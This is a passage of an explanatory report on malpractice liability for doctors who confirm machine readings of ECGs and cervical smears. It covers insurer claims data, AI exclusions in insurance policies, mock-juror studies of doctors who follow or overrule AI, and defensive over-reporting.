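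Medical Protection also excludes product liability claims, including those arising from a system's defects or technical limitations. This exclusion shouldn't affect an ordinary claim that a doctor read a tracing carelessly. But many wrong machine readings arise from technical limitations, so a cautious doctor might ask Medical Protection to confirm in writing that the exclusion wouldn't apply to such a claim.

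### Why did claims over smears fall?

The Doctors Company used to receive far more claims over cervical smears than it did by 2010. Paxton (2015) gives the figures, which come from the pathologist David Troxel:

| Years | Average number of smear claims a year |
|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | 19.7 |
| 1998–2003 | 7 |
| 2004–2010 | 1.4 |

The company therefore had only about ten such claims in the last seven years. But from 1999 to 2010 the average smear claim cost $596,455, compared with $431,964 for pathology claims in general.

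A change in how experts reviewed disputed slides may help explain the fall in claims. In 1998 the College of American Pathologists and the American Society of Cytopathology issued guidelines recommending a blinded review before an expert testified, and claims fell by almost two-thirds at about that time. An expert who couldn't find the abnormality without knowing the outcome might have advised the patient's lawyer to drop the case. But Marshall Austin, who favors blinded review, acknowledged to Paxton that the guidelines may not have caused the drop.

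The figure for 1995–1997 may also have been unusually high. Austin said that lawsuits increased sharply after the government issued new laboratory rules in 1992. Barbara Crothers, who chaired the College's cytopathology committee, told Paxton that the five-year reviews of old smears can find something atypical in 50 to 90% of cases. After Rhode Island's health department made one hospital rescreen a series of slides and amend its reports, patients filed 15 lawsuits, some by women who did not have cervical cancer. Claims would have fallen after that wave of lawsuits even if smears were read no more accurately.

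Crothers herself gave more credit to automation and better slides. By 2015 about 95% of laboratories used liquid-based preparation, which spreads the cells more evenly and stops them from drying out. She also mentioned tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers. The tests help doctors decide which women with borderline smears need a closer examination.

Imagers don't explain the timing of the decline very well. The FDA approved the ThinPrep imager in 2003, after the first big drop, and patients often sue years after the misread smear. Devices such as PAPNET came earlier but were not yet standard practice in 1998. Crothers also thought the rate of missed smears had probably not fallen. If she was right, better follow-up of patients may explain more of the decline than better reading.

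Claims against doctors of all kinds were falling too. The Doctors Company received 17 claims per 100 physicians in 2000 and fewer than seven in 2019, according to Ross in *Contributing Factors to Medical Malpractice Claims*. The Doctors Company's *Industry and Company News* credits legal reforms in the early 2000s with keeping claim frequency flat for two decades, which suggests that much of the drop came early. But a general fall of about 60% would not fully explain a 93% fall in smear claims. Some smear work may also have moved to large commercial laboratories with other insurers.

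The Doctors Company's figures can't separate these explanations, because they are three averages from a period when several things changed at once. They don't show how many smears insured doctors and their staff read, or which disputed slides had gone through an imager. To learn whether imagers reduced claims, an insurer would have to sort the claims by the year of the reading and compare the number per 100,000 smears with and without an imager. An insurer could also test whether the guidelines were holding claims down. If they were, claims should have risen after the 2014 *Adams* ruling, which did not require a blinded review, in the states where that court's rulings apply.

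### Do insurers record the machine's part?

MedPro Group's *Pathology Claims Data Snapshot* (2023) gives newer figures for pathology as a whole but does not count smears separately. It covers 144 cases that MedPro and another insurer, MLMIC, opened from 2012 to 2021. Disputes over diagnosis made up 88% of the cases and 96% of the money paid, including legal expenses.

MedPro codes each case by its contributing factors. Misinterpretation of diagnostic studies was a factor in 76% of the cases that ended in a payment to the patient, and MedPro classes it as a fault of "clinical judgment". None of its nine published categories is for a wrong machine reading. The technical skill category includes improper use of equipment, which might fit a misplaced electrode but not a wrong reading from a properly used machine. If a doctor accepted such a reading, MedPro would probably code the case as a human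 misreading.

MedPro does record other circumstances around a misreading. In one case, a pathologist mistook mononucleosis for Hodgkin's lymphoma, and a college student had chemotherapy and radiation that she didn't need. The case settled for $575,000. MedPro coded the misreading, the hospital's understaffing and the pathologist's heavy workload. It could presumably code a wrong machine reading in the same way, if somebody had kept the original reading.

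Clinical judgment was a factor in 92% of the cases opened in 2012–2014 and 69% of those opened in 2019–2021. Over the same period, the share involving problems with systems, such as those for reporting and follow-up, rose from 10% to 31%. The published data do not show which readers had used a machine, so the fall in cases involving clinical judgment cannot be attributed to better machines.

Claims over ECGs raise the same difficulty. MedPro and MLMIC take part in Candello, a national claims database run by CRICO, which insures Harvard's affiliated hospitals. CRICO (2025) names misinterpretation of diagnostic tests as an area where AI could reduce claims. But a misread ECG in that category might involve a doctor who accepted a false "normal" or one who rejected a correct warning. A researcher would have to check the individual files for the printout to tell which had happened.

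### Writing down why the machine is wrong

Ryan Shuirman, a malpractice lawyer in North Carolina, told Kusterbeck that he had recently seen many claims in which a computer's finding on an ECG or scan became the central issue. That suggests such findings matter more in practice than in the published cases.

Shuirman says there is an argument for addressing every computer finding in the notes and explaining why it does not apply. In his example, a patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The ECG shows no obvious heart attack, but the computer reports a bundle branch block, a delay in one of the heart's electrical pathways. The block may have nothing to do with the pain, but a later doctor may need to follow it up. An emergency physician who thinks the computer is wrong should say so in the notes and give the reason.

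If a doctor overrides the computer without writing a note, the patient's lawyer can tell the jury that the computer warned of the exact problem that killed the patient and the doctor ignored it. A note shows that the doctor considered the warning, even if the doctor was wrong. The reason for disagreeing matters more than the disagreement itself, because another doctor can assess a reason such as "electrode too high, repeat tracing normal." A note that says "disagree with computer" proves only that the doctor read the printout. The emergency physician in the $6 million ECG settlement always disregarded the computer, and so would have had trouble honestly giving such a reason.

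The advice takes time to follow, partly because ECG programs often print insignificant findings. Shuirman doesn't estimate how much time, but as a rough example, a cardiologist who confirms 100 ECGs a day and changes 31 of them, about the rate at Cedars-Sinai, would spend about 15 minutes a day on notes at 30 seconds each. A department could save time by requiring reasons only for findings that would change the patient's treatment if true. But a doctor who normally gives reasons would then find it harder to explain why a serious warning had no note.

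The confirming physician's notes also help the treating physician. Shuirman wants radiologists to comment on computer findings so that emergency physicians don't have to guess whether the radiologist rejected a finding or overlooked it. A cardiologist who deletes "anterior infarct" without comment can leave a colleague with a similar doubt.

A note giving reasons for disagreeing with the machine does not help a doctor who accepts a false "normal". MedPro listed documentation as a factor in only 12% of its pathology cases, compared with 85% for clinical judgment. These figures do not show whether writing reasons makes doctors look more carefully.

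Doctors who doubt the machine but follow it anyway are also at risk. The Doctors Company's *Artificial Intelligence Resources* includes a September 2026 warning from the company's chief executive, Richard Anderson, that physicians could be liable if they act on AI recommendations that conflict with their own judgment and the standard of care. A note recording that doubt would make the doctor's position worse.

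### AI exclusions in 2025 and 2026

Covington's *AI Brings New Insurance Concerns for Healthcare Providers* (2023) cites an American Medical Association survey in which doctors' main concern about AI tools was whether their malpractice insurance would cover them.

Most of the exclusions announced since then apply to insurance other than malpractice cover. A medical practice normally buys general liability cover for accidents such as a visitor's fall, and separate malpractice cover for its medical work. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has separate professional liability forms for hospitals and for physicians, as Lara (2024), California's insurance commissioner, noted in a letter to the state's Supreme Court.

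Verisk, ISO's parent company, issued optional exclusions for generative AI, dated January 2026. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that the exclusions define generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. An ECG program with fixed rules would not fit that definition, but a newer deep-learning program might if printing "atrial fibrillation" counts as creating a response. Either way, an exclusion in a practice's general liability policy does not change its doctors' malpractice cover.

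W. R. Berkley introduced an "Absolute" AI exclusion in several specialty lines, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* describes absolute exclusions in management and professional liability policies, but its examples concern company directors, employment disputes and fiduciary duties, not medical care. S&P Global reported that AIG, Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI claims. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that it may take some time to learn how many insurers use such exclusions, but quotes one person who expects rapid adoption in most types of cover.

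If a malpractice policy excluded every injury "arising out of" AI, an insurer might dispute almost any claim over a misread ECG, because most ECG machines print a diagnosis. The doctor would reply that the injury arose from a careless over-read. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

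Physicians' insurers have been more reassuring. In October 2025, Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, said in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* that the company had no AI exclusion. She said it would defend physicians in claims where AI played a role and "potentially indemnify" them, meaning pay the damages. She added that some other insurers were introducing riders (additions to a policy) or special cover for practices that rely heavily on AI. These terms may distinguish FDA-approved tools from experimental ones, which would favor doctors who use an established ECG machine or imager.

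Curi began introducing a new physicians' policy in September 2025. Its list of notable exclusions includes punitive damages and data breaches but not AI. The list is selective, so a doctor would still need to check the policy. ProAssurance, a malpractice insurer that has since joined The Doctors Company, told its agents that older policies might not adequately address errors involving AI. That risk seems small for a signed ECG or smear report, because a policy that covers professional liability and doesn't mention AI still covers the signer's carelessness.

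Insurers have also begun asking about AI on application forms. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* gives the example of Philadelphia Indemnity, which asks applicants what percentage of their revenue comes from AI software or services. Most cardiologists could answer "none". A question about whether the practice "uses AI" would be harder, because people would disagree about whether an ECG program with fixed rules counts. A doctor should ask the insurer what it means by "AI", since a wrong answer may give it grounds to dispute a later claim.

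Reliance on machine readings does not yet seem to have affected premiums much. In *Fewer Physicians Report Being Sued but Medical Malpractice Claim Severity Keeps Rising*, White (2026), the president of The Doctors Company, attributes the pressure on premiums to the rising cost of claims. An insurer that wanted to charge less to cardiologists who examine every tracing would need to know how often wrong machine readings lead to claims, and the categories MedPro publishes don't show this.

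The AMA wants to move some of the cost of AI errors away from doctors and their insurers. In November 2026 it called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and hospitals to be responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use. Such a law might protect a cardiologist who carefully over-read a tracing on the hospital's chosen machine, but probably not one who signed without looking, because makers intend a physician to review the reading. The malpractice insurer would still have to deal with that claim.

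## How do jurors judge a doctor who followed or overruled the machine?

In experiments, mock jurors judged a doctor more harshly for overruling a machine that was right than for accepting a machine's mistake. Much of the difference seems to be a penalty for disagreeing, because they judged a doctor who made the same mistake as the machine almost as harshly as one who had no machine. The experiments concern chemotherapy doses and scans of the head and chest, so they apply to ECGs and smears only by analogy.

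### The chemotherapy experiment

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in all four versions. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with a higher rating meaning less blame.

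Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants in 2023. They also surveyed German adults and German doctors. The average ratings were these:

| AI's advice | Doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
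| Standard | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard | Accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 survey, accepting standard advice scored an average of 1.9 points higher than rejecting it, a large effect (Cohen's d = 1.14, meaning the averages were 1.14 standard deviations apart). Accepting non-standard advice also scored higher than rejecting it, but the effect was small (d = 0.31). Overall, the choice to accept or reject accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.11).

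The gap of 1.9 points overstates the machine's influence, because a doctor who rejected the standard advice also gave an unusual dose. Among doctors who gave the same dose, the one whose dose matched the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher than the one whose dose didn't, whether the dose was standard or not. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points whether or not it matched the AI's advice. Participants therefore gave credit for both, but matching the AI's advice counted for nearly twice as much as giving standard care.

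Tobia and colleagues found that the ratings for each version clustered around a single peak, and 77% of participants rated both the AI and standard care as at least moderately important. This suggests that the averages don't hide two groups, one trusting the AI and the other trusting standard care.

Among US adults surveyed in 2023, the same comparison put the effect of the AI's agreement at only 0.42 points and that of standard care at 0.29. People may have become less impressed by medical AI, but the later survey also used a different panel and worded its question differently. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their US participants for failing attention checks or not finishing, while the 2020 survey excluded about a third. These differences make the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

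The German doctors' ratings are relevant because German courts usually appoint a medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. The doctors in the study were more lenient than the laypeople, but they also rated a doctor lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. American expert witnesses are also doctors, so the machine's advice might influence their opinions as well as the jury's. The sample was only 248 doctors from four academic hospitals, and few of them may have had experience as court experts.

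The patient was harmed in every version of the experiment, so the advice was wrong when the doctor accepted it and presumably right when the doctor rejected it. Every version also included the AI, so the experiment can't show whether accepting its advice protects a doctor or rejecting it adds blame.

### The radiologist who missed what the AI caught

A 2025 study in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues included a version without AI. The study is also closer to ECG reading because it concerns a missed diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and another 682 read about a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted "no"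 as siding with the plaintiff.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

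Participants judged a radiologist who missed a bleed significantly more harshly when the AI had caught it than when there was no AI (p = 0.01). They were slightly more lenient when the AI had missed it too than when there was no AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). With roughly 130 people in each version, the study could have failed to detect a modest benefit to the radiologist.

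The *NEJM AI* results are discouraging for a doctor who accepted a false "normal ECG". Half of the participants still sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed. The results suggest that following the machine mostly spares the doctor the extra blame for disagreeing with it, which makes it a weaker defense than the chemotherapy experiment might imply.

The size of the effect surprised Bernstein. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), he suggests that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". That may be part of the explanation, but a juror could also blame the radiologist more without overrating the AI. The AI's detection of the bleed is evidence that it was visible on the scan, and the radiologist had dismissed the warning.

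Another version of the story could help separate these explanations. The radiologist would read the scan without AI, and the patient's lawyer would run it through an AI program only after the lawsuit began. If the AI found the bleed, that would still suggest it was visible, but the radiologist wouldn't have ignored a warning. If participants judged the radiologist just as harshly, a patient could gain a lot by having an expert run an old tracing or slide through modern software.

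### Telling jurors how often the machine is wrong

The false omission rate is the share of the AI's "clear" results that are wrong, and the false discovery rate is the share of its alarms that are false. In the brain-bleed case, when the AI had missed the bleed, disclosing the false omission rate lowered the share siding with the plaintiff by 16 points. When the AI had caught the bleed, disclosing the false discovery rate lowered that share by 24 points, which removed the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

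The effect was much weaker in the lung-cancer case, at 7 and 6 points. With groups of about 136 people, differences that small could be due to chance. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers suggested that participants may have viewed the diseases and their outcomes differently. A defense lawyer should not count on an error rate to persuade the jury in every case.

It isn't obvious that these rates should have helped the radiologist so much. If half of an AI's alarms are correct, an alarm about a brain bleed is a very good reason to look again before giving a drug that could make the bleeding worse. The 1% false omission rate can mislead in the same way as a program's overall accuracy, because a program that called every scan clear would have the same rate if only 1% of scans showed a bleed.

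The researchers think the error rates work by reminding people that even a good reader, human or machine, sometimes misses things. If they are right, the exact figure may matter less than the reminder. But they tested only one figure for each kind of error, so a jury might react differently to a machine that rarely raises false alarms.

With ECGs, the error rate could help either side. In the Swedish primary care study, about 34% of the computer's flutter readings were wrong, but only 7% of its fibrillation readings were. A doctor who rejected a correct report of flutter could cite the 34% to explain the doubt, while a patient's lawyer could cite the 7% against a doctor who dismissed a correct report of fibrillation.

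### Does it help to look before seeing the machine's answer?

Bernstein and colleagues published a test of this in *Nature Health* in March 2026, again using the brain-bleed case. A 50-year-old arrived with signs of a stroke, and the treating doctor needed a scan to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and t-PA made the bleeding worse.

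According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist examined the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist examined it before and after seeing the AI's result, and reached the same conclusion both times.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient with a single read, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) with a double read. The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). The single-read figure is close to the 72.9% in the earlier study, and the double-read figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI.

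A second look therefore seems to remove most of the penalty for disagreeing, but the study doesn't show whether the order or the effort mattered, because the radiologist who looked first without the AI also looked twice as often. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice after seeing the AI's alarm, would separate the two. If only the effort matters, a cardiologist could get the same benefit by returning to a doubtful tracing, without hiding the printout. According to AJMC, it is also unknown whether a double reading helps when the AI has missed the abnormality too.

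Cardiologists would have to change their routine to read each ECG before seeing the machine's diagnosis. A hospital could have its software hide the printed diagnosis until the cardiologist had entered an opinion. The hospital should also record the time of each reading, because jurors may give no credit to a cardiologist who can't prove that they read the ECG independently first.

### Blame that the machine can't bear

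A patient can't sue an ECG program, but jurors may still blame it. To study what happens to that blame, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave each of 199 US adults two stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping or a loss of data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

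In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI. In 27% to 73% of those responses, depending on the method of calculation, some of the blame later moved to the user or the victim. The wide range makes it hard to say how common the shift is, and a person typing requests into a chatbot is not much like a doctor reading a tracing. Still, a physician who confirmed the machine's reading has reason to worry, particularly if preemption or a settlement has removed the device maker from the trial.

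Nguyen and colleagues also told some participants about legal rules under which a small change in the share of fault makes a large difference to the payout, such as a rule that gives nothing to a victim who is at least half to blame. A live calculator showed participants the effect of their percentages, but they rarely moved anyone across the threshold. This suggests that jurors mostly don't adjust the doctor's share of the fault to change what the patient receives.

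*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently view physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

### What a real trial would add

Bettelheim describes Bernstein's participants as "mock juries", but they gave individual answers and did not deliberate. Discussion could make the AI's effect larger or smaller. Among juries of 12 drawn at random from people like those in the brain-bleed study, about 39% would begin with a majority for the patient if the AI had also missed the bleed, and about 92% would if the AI had caught it. If the majority usually prevailed, a modest difference between individuals could become a large difference between juries. But one juror who understood false alarms might persuade the others, and many courts require more than a bare majority.

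The participants also heard no opposing experts. In the real ECG disputes with the same pattern, experts examined the tracing, and their opinions usually mattered more than the machine's printed reading. If a respected cardiologist explained why a careful reader could have rejected the machine's diagnosis, the penalty might shrink. Hindsight could increase it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's warning that jurors do not easily excuse a miss once they can see the lesion themselves.

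Some of the cases in these experiments might never reach a jury. A doctor who clearly gave standard treatment against the AI's advice could ask the judge to dismiss the claim, even though participants in the 2020 survey gave that doctor the second-lowest rating. Most claims settle, but Tobia and colleagues point out that the parties bargain with a likely verdict in mind. The experiments can help predict that verdict, but not the settlement amount.

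### How far this applies to a signed ECG or smear

The radiologist in the brain-bleed case closely resembles a confirming physician, since both interpret a recording for another doctor and sign a report. A cardiologist who rejects a correct "acute infarct" should therefore expect some extra blame, though perhaps less than the radiologist. Jurors might not think of an ordinary ECG printout as AI. Also, everyone in the brain-bleed case was waiting for the radiologist, whereas an ECG patient may already have gone home by the time the cardiologist signs.

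The results are much weaker evidence about doctors who sign a reading without checking it. In the version where the AI also missed the bleed, the radiologist had interpreted the scan and got it wrong. A cardiologist who never opened the tracing would probably fare worse than that radiologist, since participants seemed to give credit for a second look. To test this, researchers could keep the same false "normal ECG" in every version and vary only the time the cardiologist spent on the tracing, from two minutes to two seconds to none.

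Smears are harder still to compare, because the imager selects 22 fields for the cytotechnologist to review but offers no diagnosis to contradict. Jurors might still regard cancer cells in a selected field as an ignored warning. An experiment could tell only half of the participants that the imager also selects fields on healthy slides, to see whether this removes the penalty, as information about the false-alarm rate did for the brain bleed.

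## Does liability make readers check more carefully, over-report or merely sign?

There is no good evidence that the threat of a lawsuit makes people read ECGs or smears more accurately. For an ordinary reading, avoiding the risk of a lawsuit is probably worth less to the reader than the time a careful check would take. There is better evidence that liability leads to over-reporting, though most of it comes from a survey of pathologists who diagnose skin lesions. Some readers do sign without looking, and one American radiologist went to prison for it, but nobody knows how common this is among people who confirm ECGs.

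### Three possible responses

A reader who worries about liability might review more carefully, looking longer and harder for the machine's errors. The reader might instead review defensively, ordering extra checks or reporting doubtful findings as abnormal, mainly to avoid blame. Or the reader might decide that checking isn't worth the trouble and sign only as a formality. Each response would show up differently in the records.

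| Response | What the reader does | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review | Spends longer on each tracing or slide | More corrections of the machine, including of its false alarms |
| Defensive review | Calls doubtful findings abnormal and asks for repeats or second opinions | More abnormal and inadequate results and more referrals, with disease in a smaller share of the patients referred |
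| Formal sign-off | Signs the machine's text without a real look | Very short viewing times, few edits and obvious errors left in place |

Counting abnormal reports can't distinguish careful from defensive review, because both can find more disease. Suppose 100 of 10,000 women have precancerous changes, and screeners find 80 of them while raising 400 false alarms. More careful screeners might find 90 with the same 400 false alarms. Screeners who merely called more doubtful smears abnormal might also find 90, but with 900 false alarms. The share of abnormal reports that were correct would rise from 17% to 18% in the first case and fall to 9% in the second.

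Merely signing can also lead to over-reporting, because ECG programs raise many false alarms and a cardiologist who signs everything unread passes them on. Doing so saves time and avoids the extra blame that mock jurors attach to overruling a correct warning. But physicians at Cedars-Sinai often deleted "anterior infarct", which suggests that physicians are willing to reject at least some alarming statements.

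### What is a careful minute worth?

A simple calculation shows how strong the legal incentive might be. The figures are invented for illustration.

Liability saved per reading = share of readings with a relevant error × extra share of those errors caught × chance that a missed error leads to a payment × size of the payment

Suppose that 10% of machine readings contain a relevant error, and that an extra minute of careful review catches 40 percentage points more of them. One missed error in 20,000 leads to a payment of $500,000. The saving is then:

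0.10 × 0.40 × 1/20,000 × $500,000 = $1

If the minute of the reader's time costs $3, liability alone does not justify spending it. If one missed error in 5,000 led to a payment, the minute would save $4 and be worth spending. The break-even rate is about one payment per 6,700 missed errors.

Insurance weakens the incentive further, because the insurer pays the $500,000 while the reader still spends the minute checking. If the reader bears the equivalent of 10% of the loss, through higher premiums, time spent in litigation and damage to reputation, the $1 falls to 10 cents and the $4 to 40 cents. But a doctor who greatly overestimates the chance of a lawsuit may check more than these figures justify.

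An extra minute of checking may be worth much more to the patient than to the reader. Most missed errors, like those in the Swedish primary care study, probably never lead to a claim. If one missed error in 1,000 caused $500,000 of harm, whether or not anyone sued, the extra minute would prevent $20 of harm on average and cost $3.

The calculation also assumes that every reading is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose that a fifth of the readings, such as those from patients with pacemakers, contain four-fifths of the errors. The error rate in that group is 40%, and the minute saves $4 even at one payment per 20,000 missed errors. For the remaining readings, it saves only 25 cents. A reader who responded sensibly to liability would therefore slow down for the difficult tracings and hurry through the rest.

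The most doubtful assumption is that a willing reader can catch so many more errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, an older language model. They caught 15.8% of these statements and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Ashoo also describes a randomized trial in which physicians who saw error-prone AI advice were 76% accurate, compared with 90% in the control group, although all the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training.

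Both studies concerned written advice, and a cardiologist who can see the tracing is more likely to spot a mistake. But if danger to the patient does not make readers check more carefully, liability may not either. If the extra minute raised the share of errors caught by only 10 percentage points, the $4 saving would fall to $1.

### Do worried readers over-report?

In *Malpractice Concerns, Defensive Medicine, and the Histopathology Diagnosis of Melanocytic Skin Lesions*, Titus, Reisch and colleagues (2018) surveyed 207 pathologists in ten US states whose work included telling harmless moles from melanoma. Of these, 27.5% said that concern about malpractice pushed them toward a more severe diagnosis, while only three said it pushed them toward a milder one.

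Nearly all (95.2%) reported taking at least one precaution because of such concerns. They asked for second opinions (92.3%), requested more slides from the same tissue (87.0%), recommended that a surgeon take more tissue (66.2%) or ordered further laboratory tests (62.3%).

The 95.2% figure is probably too high as a measure of defensive review, because almost all of the pathologists found these lesions challenging, and a second opinion on a difficult slide may simply be good care. The push toward a more severe diagnosis is more troubling, because it can lead to needless surgery and a frightening label. But a pathologist who can't decide between two diagnoses may reasonably choose the one that is safer for the patient.

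Having been sued made no clear difference to whether pathologists said they leaned toward a more severe diagnosis. Among those who had never been sued, 29.5% said they did, compared with 3 of the 12 who had been sued over a skin lesion and 23.2% of those sued over something else. Years of practice mattered more: 35.0% of those with less than 20 years' experience of these lesions said they did, compared with 10.9% of those with 20 years or more. A general fear of lawsuits may therefore affect diagnoses more than an actual lawsuit does, although 12 people are too few to rule out a difference.

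Titus and colleagues relied on what the pathologists said about themselves and did not check whether their diagnoses had changed. The survey asked directly about malpractice, which may have led some pathologists to blame it for caution they would have shown anyway. The result also doesn't apply directly to smears. Screeners are supposed to pass doubtful smears to somebody else, so a high referral rate may only mean that they are following the rules.

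For ECGs and scans, the concern that liability will lead doctors to order extra tests is still a prediction. Michael Bernstein, who led the mock-juror studies of radiologists, told Bettelheim that doctors might order follow-up scans and exams to protect themselves when they disagree with AI. His experiments tested how jurors judge doctors and did not measure doctors' own behavior.

### What changed in Ireland after Morrissey?

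The High Court's May 2019 decision in Ruth Morrissey's case looks like a good test of defensive review, because many doctors thought it had made the law stricter.

Michael Cush, the lawyer for Quest Diagnostics, told the Supreme Court that laboratories reported about 90% of slides as negative. He argued that if screeners needed absolute confidence in every negative result, that rate would fall, and there would be more false positives and more rescreening (The Irish Times' *People screening for cancer should not be ‘frightened of the courts’*). A fall to 88% would leave 2,000 more women in every 100,000 without a negative result.

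Members of the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, were worried too. The Oireachtas' *Health Screening Programmes* (2019), the record of a debate that month, includes a warning attributed to Professor Donal Brennan that a woman with a normal cervix could end up having a hysterectomy because nobody would call her sample normal. The health minister told staff to carry on as before.

Cush made these predictions while arguing for a client that wanted the decision overturned. Apparently no one has published a comparison of abnormal or inadequate results before and after the ruling that would show whether he was right.

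*The impact of the CervicalCheck controversy on provision of colposcopy services* (Cheung, 2021) comes closest to measuring the effect of liability. It covers referrals to the National Maternity Hospital in Dublin for colposcopy, an examination of the cervix through a magnifying instrument. Referrals for a "suspicious cervix" rose from 10.1% in the two years before March 2018 to 14.2% in the two years after. Cheung attributes the rise to a lack of confidence in clinical practice and test results, and warns that extra surveillance can delay diagnosis for the women at highest risk.

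The increase fits defensive review, but it is weak evidence about the effect of liability for misreading smears. A doctor or nurse makes a "suspicious cervix" referral because of what they notice when examining the woman, so these referrals could rise even if laboratories read every slide as before. The later period also began more than a year before the Morrissey ruling and includes the publicity about women who had not heard about the reviews of their old smears. That publicity may have made patients more anxious and clinicians more cautious.

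In 2018 the minister also added to the laboratories' work by offering every eligible woman an extra smear. According to the National Screening Service's *Implementation of Prof MacCraith Report* (2023), this sent the laboratories about 100,000 more samples, an increase of 30%. That increase could lengthen turnaround times even if screeners spent no longer on each slide, so anyone attributing slow results to fear of litigation would first have to account for it.

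The clearest reaction to the ruling itself came from a private laboratory owned by a large global operator, which wrote to doctors that it would no longer process cervical smears, citing the ruling and "recent controversies" (Business Post, *Private lab refuses to process smear tests after High Court ruling*). Withdrawal is a fourth possible response to liability, and it may do more damage than over-reporting if the remaining laboratories can't take on the work. But this was one company, and the ruling was only one of its stated reasons.

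Later figures can't settle the question either. Reilly reports that CervicalCheck switched to testing samples for HPV on 30 March 2020, less than two weeks after the Supreme Court's main ruling, and that the pandemic had suspended screening. A laboratory that tests for HPV first normally examines the cells only in samples that contain the virus, so a larger share of the slides it reads will be abnormal. CervicalCheck's published results for 2020–2022 therefore can't be compared with the old 90% negative rate.

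Chief Justice Clarke answered predictions that screening would collapse by pointing out that British courts applied the same approach and that screening there had not become unworkable. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't rule out a rise in false alarms small enough for a large programme to absorb.

### Signing without looking

The clearest legal finding about formal sign-off concerns X-rays and other scans. Rajashakher Reddy, an Atlanta radiologist, ran a company that read images for hospitals in the south-eastern United States. According to the US Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011), he signed more than 70,000 reports in eight months but viewed images fewer than 5,900 times, so he cannot have looked at more than about one study in twelve. Assistants who were not doctors had examined most of the images and written the reports, and employees signed some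 of them with his password while he was on a plane.

A jury convicted Reddy of health care, mail and wire fraud, and of obstructing the investigation. The judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison, fined him $15,000 and ordered him to pay $919,000 in restitution. Reddy had deceived the hospitals by presenting the assistants' conclusions as his own, and the prosecution did not depend on a wrong report having injured a patient.

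A cardiologist who was paid to interpret ECGs but signed the machine's readings without opening the tracings might face a similar accusation. However, the hospitals did not know that assistants were reading their images, whereas everyone knows that an ECG machine prints a diagnosis. Prosecutors would have to show that the cardiologist knowingly passed off the machine's work as a professional reading. A signature also does not always certify that the signer examined the test personally, as the reports on Kimberlee Sander's smears showed. No comparable prosecution or disciplinary decision over ECGs or smears seems to have been published.

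Investigators in the case also had evidence of signing without reading, in computer records of who had opened each image. Reddy ordered his staff to destroy those records and invent replacements. Such records would prove less about ECGs if the tracing appears on the same screen as the button that confirms it, because the system would record that the cardiologist had opened the tracing even if it was open for only two seconds.

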